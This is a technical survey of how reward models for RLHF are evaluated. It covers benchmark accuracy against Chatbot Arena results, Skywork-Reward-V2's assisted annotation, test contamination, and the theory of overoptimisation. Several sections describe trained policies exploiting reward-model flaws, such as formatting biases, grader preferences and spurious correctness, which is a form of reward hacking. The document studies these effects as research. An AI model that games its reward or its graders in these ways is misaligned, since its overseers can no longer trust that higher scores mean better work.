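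Real curves fall less steeply. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward's curves peaked at an average of 56.5% over the five subjects and ended at an average of 46.2% at K = 32. Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model in the study, averaged 63.3% at its peaks and 60.5% at K = 32. Many reward models' curves turned down on programming. Given one correct program and one faulty one, InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct one higher only 44% of the time.

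A curve that is still rising at K = 32 doesn't guarantee safe training. Like the best-of-16 test, it gives little information about how the reward model scores very rare responses.

Developers still use both test sets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) plots best-of-N curves for the same five subjects, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes the votes and the checkable answers among its benchmarks.

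### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

For the voting experiment, the Berkeley researchers chose nine popular reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. All nine scored the same pool of responses, 16 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. Chatbot Arena supplied 7,000 of the prompts, and the rest came from MMLU-Pro and MATH. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen response, and the rejected response came from a random position in its ranking, the same position for all nine models.

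The researchers then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of picks with DPO, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Prompts, responses and training settings were identical, so any differences between the resulting policies came from the reward models' picks or from chance. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with the original model and two other Llama models. About 6,100 people cast 12,190 votes and saw the models' names only after voting.

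| Reward model | Agreement with individual votes | Correlation with voters' ranking of chatbots | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
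| *None (original model)* | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

(Arena Scores come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Each has a margin of error of about 10 points.)

The best policy's 38-point lead over the original model corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it. This lead covers three quarters of the gap between the original and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228. Four policies were clearly better than the original. The bottom four were indistinguishable from it and from one another, so training with some of the most highly rated reward models of 2024 produced no detectable gain in votes. The policy trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model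 came last, so reward model size was not a reliable guide either.

### Which measurements predicted the votes

Accuracy on individual votes best predicted the policies' performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a correlation of 0.77, and the overall accuracies in the table give 0.71. Agreement with the voters' ranking of chatbots barely predicted performance. This makes sense because the reward models had to choose among 16 responses from a single model, and knowing which chatbots people like doesn't help with that.

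Accuracy on checkable answers, averaged over the five subjects, predicted the votes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60 from the published scores. Mathematics had the highest correlation of any single subject, at 0.75, while GPQA and IFEval had correlations of only about 0.15. The peak and end point of the best-of-K curve were weaker predictors than accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that these measures may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

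The paper also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The proposed explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. That is plausible for reinforcement learning, but the policies in this experiment learned from a fixed set of responses, so they had little opportunity to search for weaknesses.

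These votes also produced the negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and results after training. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its 27B model beat the runner-up, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by more than four points on the hard chat questions. Policies trained with these two reward models finished at the bottom of the table. The Skywork developers wrote that it was unclear whether high RewardBench scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. But the negative correlation is poor evidence that a high RewardBench score leads to worse results after training. The Berkeley researchers had picked all nine reward models for their high scores, and within such a narrow range a few unusual results can determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

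### How much nine policies can show

With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category with the votes. Even if none were truly related to the votes, about four would look statistically significant by chance, so the best results are probably somewhat inflated.

The correlation between accuracy on votes and Arena Score depends heavily on the two Athene models, and falls from 0.71 to 0.28 without them. Several of the Berkeley researchers had helped build those two models, which is another reason to replicate the result with different models.

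PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench in this comparison because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts all came from Chatbot Arena. Prompts and tastes were therefore similar at every stage. A developer whose users have different tastes might find a weaker connection.

Voters may have rewarded style. On votes where people preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched their choice more often than any other reward model, yet the policy trained with it came last. To check for the effect of style, the researchers recalculated the Arena Scores with adjustments for length and formatting. The best policy's lead over the original model shrank only from 38 points to 32, and the order hardly changed. But the adjustment doesn't cover flattery or a confident tone, which sometimes lead people to approve of worse answers.

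The most serious limitation is the offline training. In DPO, the reward model scores one batch of responses and the policy never gets a reward for new ones, so the experiment couldn't test for the drift towards overrated responses that reinforcement learning can cause. Lai and colleagues point this out, and in their own reinforcement learning experiments the correlation between accuracy on PPE's votes and the policies' average results was only 0.22. Those experiments aren't a direct replication, because they graded the policies with benchmarks and their reward models all scored between 62% and 66% on the votes.

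The Berkeley results also suggest that the effect of better labels would be hard to detect this way. Across the nine reward models, one extra point of accuracy goes with about 4 more Arena points, but individual policies typically fall about 13 points above or below that trend. If assisted labels raised a reward model's accuracy by 2 points, the expected gain would be 8 Arena points, less than the margin of error from the roughly 2,000 votes that each policy received. That estimate assumes that accuracy gained from better labels would have the same effect as the accuracy differences among these nine models, which also varied in size and base model.

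### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench*, from April 2026, repeats the test for individual tastes, without public voters. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of what one user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote the chosen response to follow the list and the rejected one to avoid it. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model tested, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

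The researchers tested whether these scores predict results by using six reward models to select among 16 responses and to train policies with PPO. The policy was a small model with half a billion parameters, and an LLM judge graded its answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy on two older sets of personalised preferences correlated less with results, at 0.03 to 0.14. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only six reward models a rank correlation must reach about 0.89. A firmer result would require more reward models, since testing each one on more questions would not help much.

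The paper puts more weight on another measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, on which the benchmark scores 0.92 for selection and 0.93 for PPO, out of 1. Most of each score comes from correctly ranking the best reward model first. A ranking that did this but reversed the order of the other five would still score 0.90.

The weak rank correlations depend heavily on InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. It was by far the least accurate of the six reward models, at about 54%, yet its results were second best in both tests. Without it, the correlation for PPO would be 0.90 instead of 0.37. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and four of the six policies ended up worse than the starting model in at least one subject. These runs may have tested the reward models' resistance to overoptimisation more than their knowledge of personal tastes.

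One result does match the Berkeley experiment. InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the best policy of the six, and the larger InternLM2-20B-Reward produced the worst. The smaller model's policy had also scored higher than the larger one's in the public votes, by 31 points. The smaller reward model had been one percentage point more accurate on individual votes, while the larger had been three percentage points more accurate on checkable answers.

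## Skywork-Reward-V2: measuring better annotation by benchmark averages

The reward models in the RewardBench 2 and Berkeley experiments differed in data, size and base model, so those results offer little evidence about how to annotate. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, tested this more directly in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025). It varied the help that raters received and measured how much the resulting reward model's average benchmark score rose.

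The project's main model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on 26 million preference pairs and averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 73.8, though it is nearly nine times as large.

### Gold and silver labels

Skywork collected 40 million labelled pairs from more than 40 public sources, without writing any new responses, and then had to work out which labels to trust. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs.

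The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models first described each pair's type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, and what a good answer needed, and they wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Raters then checked some of the pairs with the description in front of them. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult assistants such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they couldn't leave the decision to a model. Skywork calls the results gold labels and counts them as human annotation, though models clearly assisted the raters. For many objective pairs, a model had already judged each response correct or incorrect, the kind of help that caused over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

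Each round then went through three steps:

1. Skywork trained a reward model on the silver labels, which came from language models, and tested it on the gold ones.
2. It searched the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If the reward model gave the gold label a probability p of 0.5 or less, the search fetched eight similar pairs. Otherwise it fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four more and a pair with p = 0.95 brought in one.
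3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Skywork sampled each model's verdict repeatedly and pooled the votes. These became new silver labels.

The second stage used no raters. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on gold labels checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Broadly, a pair was kept if the gold-only model agreed with its original label and either the first-stage model or the language models did too. This left 26 million pairs. An experimental "40M" version of the main model was also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

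People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older Skywork reward models filtered the labels together, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that the filter finds wrong labels and doesn't just make the labels match one model's preferences.

The human annotation effort was small. Fewer than 20 raters, with some of the authors helping, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

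### Which gains exceed the noise

To compare three annotation methods, Skywork repeated the first round with each one and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. The same raters used all three methods, but labelled a different set of pairs each time so that they couldn't remember the answers.

| What raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| *No new labels (starting model)* | 71.0 | – |
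| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the description and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets of pairs had a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy, but one could still have been better for training than another. Skywork therefore trained a reward model on each set before the experiment. The models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points, which reflects both differences between the sets and randomness in training.

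The 0.4-point gain from plain review is smaller than the spread between the sets, so it could easily be noise. The description and guideline added another 0.7 points, barely more than that spread, and the tools added 2.1.

A spread of 0.6 points across three models suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 for one model and 0.5 for the difference between two. Because three values give only a rough estimate, a difference would have to be about 2 points to be significant at the 95% level. The gain from the tools is close to that threshold, and the 2.8-point gap between plain review and the full protocol is clearly above it. The assistance as a whole therefore probably raised the benchmark score, but the value of the guidelines alone is unproven. A few repeated runs of each arm would have made these comparisons more conclusive.

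The gain could have causes other than better labels. Raters discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, and Skywork prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones. Benchmarks also consist mostly of clear-cut pairs, which the researchers suspect is partly why clear training data raises scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing pairs that resemble test items. If the raters used the full protocol last, they may also have done better because they had more practice.

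The comparison also leaves out cost. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes, and many of the slow ones presumably involved looking things up. Skywork didn't test whether spending the same money on a larger number of plain labels would have worked better.

### Filtering by models alone

A companion experiment included an arm close to critic-only, in which language models filtered the new pairs without human help. This raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points. Filtering by raters raised it by 2.3, and giving the language models retrieved gold examples added 0.9, for the same total of 3.2.

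*Skywork-Reward-V2* concludes from this that human curation is crucial. But people reviewing pairs without help had gained only 0.4 points, and models alone also achieved little in this round. Nearly all of the improvement came from combining the two.

The gap widened over eight rounds. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0, and 83.0 after adding pairs with reversed labels. With model filtering instead, it reached 74.2, and 74.5 with reversed pairs. Reversing labels therefore added 4 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, which suggests that the gold labels were most useful for finding incorrect public labels.

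The poor result for labelling by models alone may already be out of date. When Skywork had all the language models it used for labelling vote directly on the benchmarks, they averaged 86.0, about level with the main V2 model. On PPE's checkable answers, they scored 89.6 and the V2 model scored 83.4. Judges that good should produce useful labels. The ablation probably found otherwise because it tested the first round, and Skywork brought in stronger models, some with web search, late in the project.

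Skywork also measured how often different methods reproduced its gold labels. On objective pairs, unaided people did so 81% of the time, language models 75%, and language models with retrieved gold examples 93%. These figures can't show which method is most accurate, because raters with AI tools produced the gold labels, and any method that resembles that process will match them more often.

### Benchmarks that disagree

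Skywork averaged seven benchmarks because it had found any single one unreliable. In its comparison of 31 open reward models, those that scored above 90 on the first RewardBench were not consistently better elsewhere than those that scored around 80. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reward model | First RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
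| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 56.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

(The other five are PPE's votes, PPE's checkable answers, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.)

Models with higher RewardBench scores also tend to score higher on its successor here, but their average on the other five benchmarks moves in both directions. Part of the reason is that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Much of that data was Skywork's first dataset, from 2024. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* likewise notes that the highest RewardBench scorer in its pool shares training data with a Skywork model. The 16 high scores are therefore closer to one success than to 16 independent ones, since any quirk of the shared training recipe that suits the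 benchmark appears in all of them.

The published correlations between benchmarks look contradictory at first. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) points to a correlation of 0.03 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's votes in Skywork's data. Malik and colleagues report 0.89 for the same two benchmarks, and between 0.93 and 0.98 for every other pair they tested.

The results differ because the two studies compared different sets of reward models. Malik and colleagues' 17 include the three trained on flipped labels, which would do badly on any benchmark, whereas Skywork compared working models from many teams. Skywork's low figure also depends heavily on one model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B. Among the 24 conventional reward models in its full results, the correlation is about 0.04 with that model and about 0.3 without it. A weak correlation is still the more realistic expectation for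 a developer choosing among competent reward models.

### How test prompts reach preference data

Given that disagreement, Wang, lead author of the competing HelpSteer2 dataset, found it suspicious that V2 improved on every benchmark at once. One possible explanation is contamination, which had already affected the first Skywork dataset.

That dataset had about 80,000 pairs, a third of them from a collection called Magpie Ultra. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation template, and the model fills in a plausible user's question. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the questions in Magpie Ultra. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that some of them matched RewardBench prompts almost word for word. He guessed that Meta had trained Llama on the prompts and the model was reproducing them. Test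 items can therefore enter a dataset without anyone copying them. Training prompts can also end up in a benchmark, as some RewardBench prompts came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

The overlap covered 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts (23%), and nearly four fifths of those were mathematics or code. Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained its two reward models. Their RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3, although removing an unfair advantage should have lowered them.

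A shared prompt inflates a score only if the training label also teaches the preference under test, which these labels may not have done. *RM-R1* (2025) found another defect in Magpie Ultra, a stray formatting marker from a chat template that appeared in all of the rejected responses and none of the chosen ones. A reward model could learn to detect the marker instead of judging the answers, so having fewer of these pairs may have helped. Gains of half a point could also be noise.

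The same check still matched 460 RewardBench prompts in the cleaned dataset, v0.2, though *Skywork-Reward* reports that removing those matches made almost no difference to the scores. Other public datasets had more overlap. In Preference 700K, which many open reward models used, 15,349 prompts matched 800 of RewardBench's. Lambert lists further cases found during work on the Tülu 3 models, including overlap between UltraFeedback and the factual test TruthfulQA.

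### What overlap checks miss

Most checks look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the training data and the test. The choice of n is a compromise, because short runs flag common phrases and long runs miss short questions. A ten-word question, for example, can't contain a 13-word match.

Lambert's script for the first dataset searched for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. For V2, Skywork first removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a test item, but about 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. It later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to separate real matches from stock phrases, and found no further contamination. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) avoids false alarms by also requiring matches to share a specific detail, such as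 a title or a name, and removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

None of these methods reliably catches a paraphrase. Wang adds that just reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can hide it. The base model may also have seen the test before any preference training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises this concern about Qwen2.5, which was trained on huge amounts of web text. Searching the preference data would not reveal this. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which presents another benchmark, excludes reward models known to have trained on data similar to its test set. This exclusion depends on developers disclosing their data, and Skywork released V2 without its preference pairs.

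Wang therefore tested the finished models on JudgeBench, whose knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. This shouldn't change which response is right. The 40M version's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%. The main V2 model and three other Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

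This suggests that the 40M version had learned something specific to JudgeBench's format, though its drop exceeded the main model's by only 14 questions out of 154. Wang calls the result possible evidence of contamination, not proof. It gives little reason to suspect the main V2 model, whose drop was the smallest of the five.

Three comparisons help narrow down where the main model's gains came from. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3, or 6.5 points less than the one built on Llama. Changing the base model therefore made twice as much difference as the full annotation protocol had in the ablation. Wang suggests that Llama may have already been trained on some test items.

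Llama can't fully explain the results, because Gemma 2 9B also did well with the new data. It scored 86.1 on RM-Bench, while *Patterning in Practice* reports 66.9 for the same base model trained on Skywork's older dataset. That 19-point gain must come mostly from the new data, whether because its labels are better, there is more of it, or it contains test items.

RewardBench 2 is the hardest of the seven benchmarks to contaminate, because it appeared only a month before V2 and most of its prompts were previously unreleased. The main V2 model beat INF-ORM by a substantial 7.6 points there, but this was less than its lead of 9.8 to 19.0 points on the five benchmarks in the last column of the table above. The smaller lead could be due to inflated scores on the older benchmarks or to INF-ORM's already high score on RewardBench 2.

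### Policies trained with the new reward models

Wang also objected that the first version of the V2 paper had no downstream test. A later version adds one. Skywork fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on example answers, and then trained each by reinforcement learning with four reward models. The policy scores are averages over four chat evaluations: MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of ArenaHard.

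| Reward model | Average over seven benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None (before reinforcement learning)* | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policy models, a reward model with a higher benchmark average produced a better policy. The best results slightly exceed the scores of the two models' official chat versions (40.2 and 51.2). The results don't show the plateau that Malik and colleagues found, perhaps because these reward models differ more in quality. A mismatch in lineage did no obvious harm either, since the Llama-based reward model produced the best Qwen policy.

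The most informative comparison is between the first and last reward models, which share a base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on the new data instead of the old improved the Llama policy by 9.3 points and the Qwen policy by 6.4. These gains are better evidence for the new dataset than any of its benchmark scores, and they are large enough that they are unlikely to be noise, even though Skywork reports only one result for each combination.

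They still don't isolate the annotation method, because the new dataset is over 300 times as large as the old one. Two choices also favoured the V2 models. The training prompts came from Skywork's own pool of preference data, so they were similar to those the V2 reward models had been trained on. And language models grade all four evaluations and also produced most of V2's labels, so the policies may have learned to write the kind of answers the graders score highly.

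Skywork's human evaluation tested the reward models, not the policies. On a private set of preference pairs, the main V2 model agreed with people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper doesn't report the number of pairs or whether these people followed the same protocol as the raters who made the gold labels. If they did, the V2 model had an advantage because it had learned that protocol's conventions.

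Giving raters search and AI tools raised reward models' benchmark scores by 3.2 points. Skywork trained no policies with the reward models from its annotation experiment, so it is still untested whether the tools also lead to a better policy.

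## Equally accurate reward models that train different policies

Skywork's policy experiments compared reward models with very different benchmark averages, but in February 2026 Lai and colleagues compared two with almost the same scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both are generative reward models, which write an assessment before they give a verdict. They used each one to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

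| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B: correct verdicts with a wrong reason | RRM-32B: correct verdicts with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (human preferences) | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE's votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

During training, the reward model compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed answer from another model. It gave +1 if it preferred the policy's response and −1 if it didn't. Responses much longer than the fixed answer got −1 automatically, so padding alone can't explain the collapse.

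Lai and colleagues plot the collapse without giving a score. The correlations they report elsewhere in the paper imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8 over eight evaluations, though this score could be from a checkpoint before the worst of the decline. The policy averaged 53.9 before training and 59.1 after training with Qwen3-14B.

This comparison covers only one pair of reward models. RRM-32B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-14B and specialises in judging, while Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model from the same family as the policy. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, PPO did worse when the reward model and policy had different lineages, and this may have contributed to the result here.

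### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call spurious correctness, where a reward model picks the better response for a bad reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. One response offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because its list is easy to scan.

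Two reward models can get the same accuracy on a benchmark and still train different policies. Suppose that in 75% of test pairs the better response has bullet points and the worse one doesn't, and the reverse is true in the other 25%. A reward model that scores responses only on whether they have bullet points is right 75% of the time. A model that scores the content but makes random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs has the same accuracy. Training with the first model teaches the policy to put bullet points in everything. With the second, the random mistakes largely average out during training, and the policy learns to write better content.

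Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reason for each item and then judged whether a reward model's reason matched it. This favors models that reason like Gemini, because a correct verdict can have several good reasons. Gemini's own rate of wrong reasons, 1.7% on RewardBench 2, was the lowest of any model tested. In a check on 53 items, Gemini's judgments agreed well with people's (F1 of 0.90), but those people also compared reasons with Gemini's reference.

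Across seven reward models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the trained policy's average score was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When Lai and colleagues counted only correct verdicts with matching reasons, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. Most of that difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The experiment shows that a disastrous reward model can still score well on accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that accuracy is useless for judging the other six.

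Two of the seven reward models allow a more controlled comparison because both started from Qwen3-8B and trained on the same data with the same settings. The first was rewarded for any correct verdict, and the second only for a correct verdict with a matching reason. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, but on PPE's votes, 47.4% of the first model's correct verdicts had a wrong reason, compared with 34.9% of the second's. The policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7, respectively. The difference is modest, and the second model's policy did worse at following precise instructions (26.9 against 30.3). The result still suggests that written reasons, including human critiques, can improve a reward model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

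### Overoptimisation and label noise

The collapse with RRM-32B is a case of overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton made measurable in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one reward model as the truth, trained others to imitate it using its labels, and optimised policies against the imitations. The true score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept climbing. This method avoids having people judge every policy, but it can only reproduce errors that come from imitating a reward model, which may differ from those that come from imitating people.

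Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same approach to test what accuracy predicts. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of the training labels flipped at random. Each of the ten took a turn as the truth while the other nine served as imperfect reward models, which gives 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible gain the policy achieved:

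(gain in true reward from training on the imperfect model) / (gain in true reward from training on the truth).

The correlation between this share and the imperfect model's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The conditions favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models had the same base model and differed only in label noise, and the accuracy test used the same prompts as the policies. Even so, accuracy explained only about 41% of the variation after PPO (0.64² = 0.41). On average, choosing the most accurate reward model for PPO was about as good as always getting the second-best policy.

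Reward model accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, which moves the policy further, accuracy was more predictive when the pairs compared a very good response with a middling one. A benchmark that pairs good answers with plainly bad ones is therefore better suited to best-of-N. By the same logic, a critic that helps raters find glaring bugs may do less for PPO than one that helps them tell a good answer from an excellent one.

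A reward model's accuracy on a subject also predicted PPO results on that subject poorly. For mathematics, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but 0.15 with PPO results, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others. Sampling the test responses from the policy itself didn't consistently improve the predictions, but using more responses per prompt did, even with the total number of annotations held fixed.

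Simple noise can't explain why equally accurate reward models lead to different amounts of overoptimisation. If a reward is the true value plus random noise, the responses with the highest rewards tend to have lucky noise, and their true value falls short of their reward. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. When the true values and the noise both follow normal distributions, the share of pairs in the right order is

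accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between reward and true value. At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71, so a response whose reward is 2 standard deviations above average should be about 1.4 standard deviations above average in true value.

Under these assumptions, two reward models with the same accuracy would lose the same amount to noise, and a higher reward would always mean a higher expected true value. But Wen and colleagues found that real reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently. A collapse like the one with RRM-32B requires errors that the policy can learn to exploit, such as a fixed preference for certain formatting.

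### Three responses and three reward models

A small example shows how equally accurate reward models can train different policies. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting policy chooses each a third of the time, so its expected true value is 0.5. Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 reaches the exact optimum, where each response's probability is proportional to exp(reward/β).

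| Reward model | Rewards for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the rewards | Expected true value after training | The same with normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the top | 0.9, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Wrong at the bottom | 1, 0, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right but narrow | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The reward model that misranks the top two responses scores B, the mediocre one, 0.1 above A. That gap makes the policy 2.7 times as likely to give B as A, so it gives B 73% of the time. The other reward model misranks B and C, which makes no practical difference because the policy trained on it almost always gives A.

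A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the narrow reward model, which has perfect accuracy but trains the worst policy. It scores A only 0.01 higher than B, which makes the trained policy just 1.1 times as likely to produce A as B, so training hardly changes the policy.

### The spread of the scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result about the speed of training. Their key quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two responses drawn at random. If the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, is V, then the time needed to raise the expected true reward by any fixed amount is at least proportional to

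V^(−1/3).

When scores are close together, the objective is nearly flat, so its gradient gives the policy little direction. The proof also shows that the slope can't suddenly steepen later, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. In the example above, the narrow reward model's variance is about 3,000 times smaller than the others', so this minimum time is about 14 times as long. Training with the narrow model is therefore slow, and it also ends at a worse optimum.

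Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In that proof, the inaccurate model must still score the right responses higher among those the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no ranking of reward models holds for every policy. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, an imperfect reward sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did, because its scores were further apart.

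The proofs assume exact gradients, and those that compare reward models also assume a policy with a separate parameter for every response. The theory explains slow training better than it explains a collapse. In the R-Align experiment, the reward rose steadily with both reward models, so low variance is unlikely to have caused the problem with RRM-32B.

Rescaling can remove much of the problem. Multiplying the narrow model's rewards by 50 has the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, and it raises the policy's expected true value from 0.53 to 0.997. As Razin and colleagues point out, it therefore only makes sense to compare variance once the reward models are on a common scale. A single scaling factor can't fix every case, though. A reward model may score easy prompts high and hard ones low while barely separating the responses to any one prompt. Its scores then vary widely overall,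 but the policy can't use the variation between prompts because it doesn't choose them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, rescales every prompt separately. It samples several responses and replaces each reward with

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

For a group containing A, B and C, GRPO normalises the narrow rewards to 1.22, 0 and −1.22. With β still at 0.1, the policy would choose A almost every time. This is only a guide to the size of the effect, because GRPO recalculates these values as the policy changes.

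Normalisation also enlarges incorrect gaps. For the reward model that is wrong at the top, the gap between B and A grows from 0.1 to 0.22. B becomes about nine times as likely as A, and the expected true value falls from 0.63 to 0.55. Random errors grow in the same way. If four responses are equally good and a reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500, GRPO gives those tiny differences as much weight as it would give the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

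Differences in reward scale complicate comparisons between assisted and unassisted labels. Suppose careful raters would prefer one response 95% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 2.9. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the labels favor that response 77% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.2. A critic that removed those flips would more than double the gap without changing the ranking. At a fixed β, the resulting policy could look better only because it had moved further from its starting point. The developer could have achieved much of that gain without the critic by lowering β, so β needs to be tuned separately for each arm of the experiment.

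### Errors that do no harm

A reward model can also separate scores well and still make errors that matter, like the one that misranks the top responses. Shang and colleagues consider errors mostly harmless if they affect very unlikely responses or responses that still score below the policy's average, unless the underrated response is the best one.

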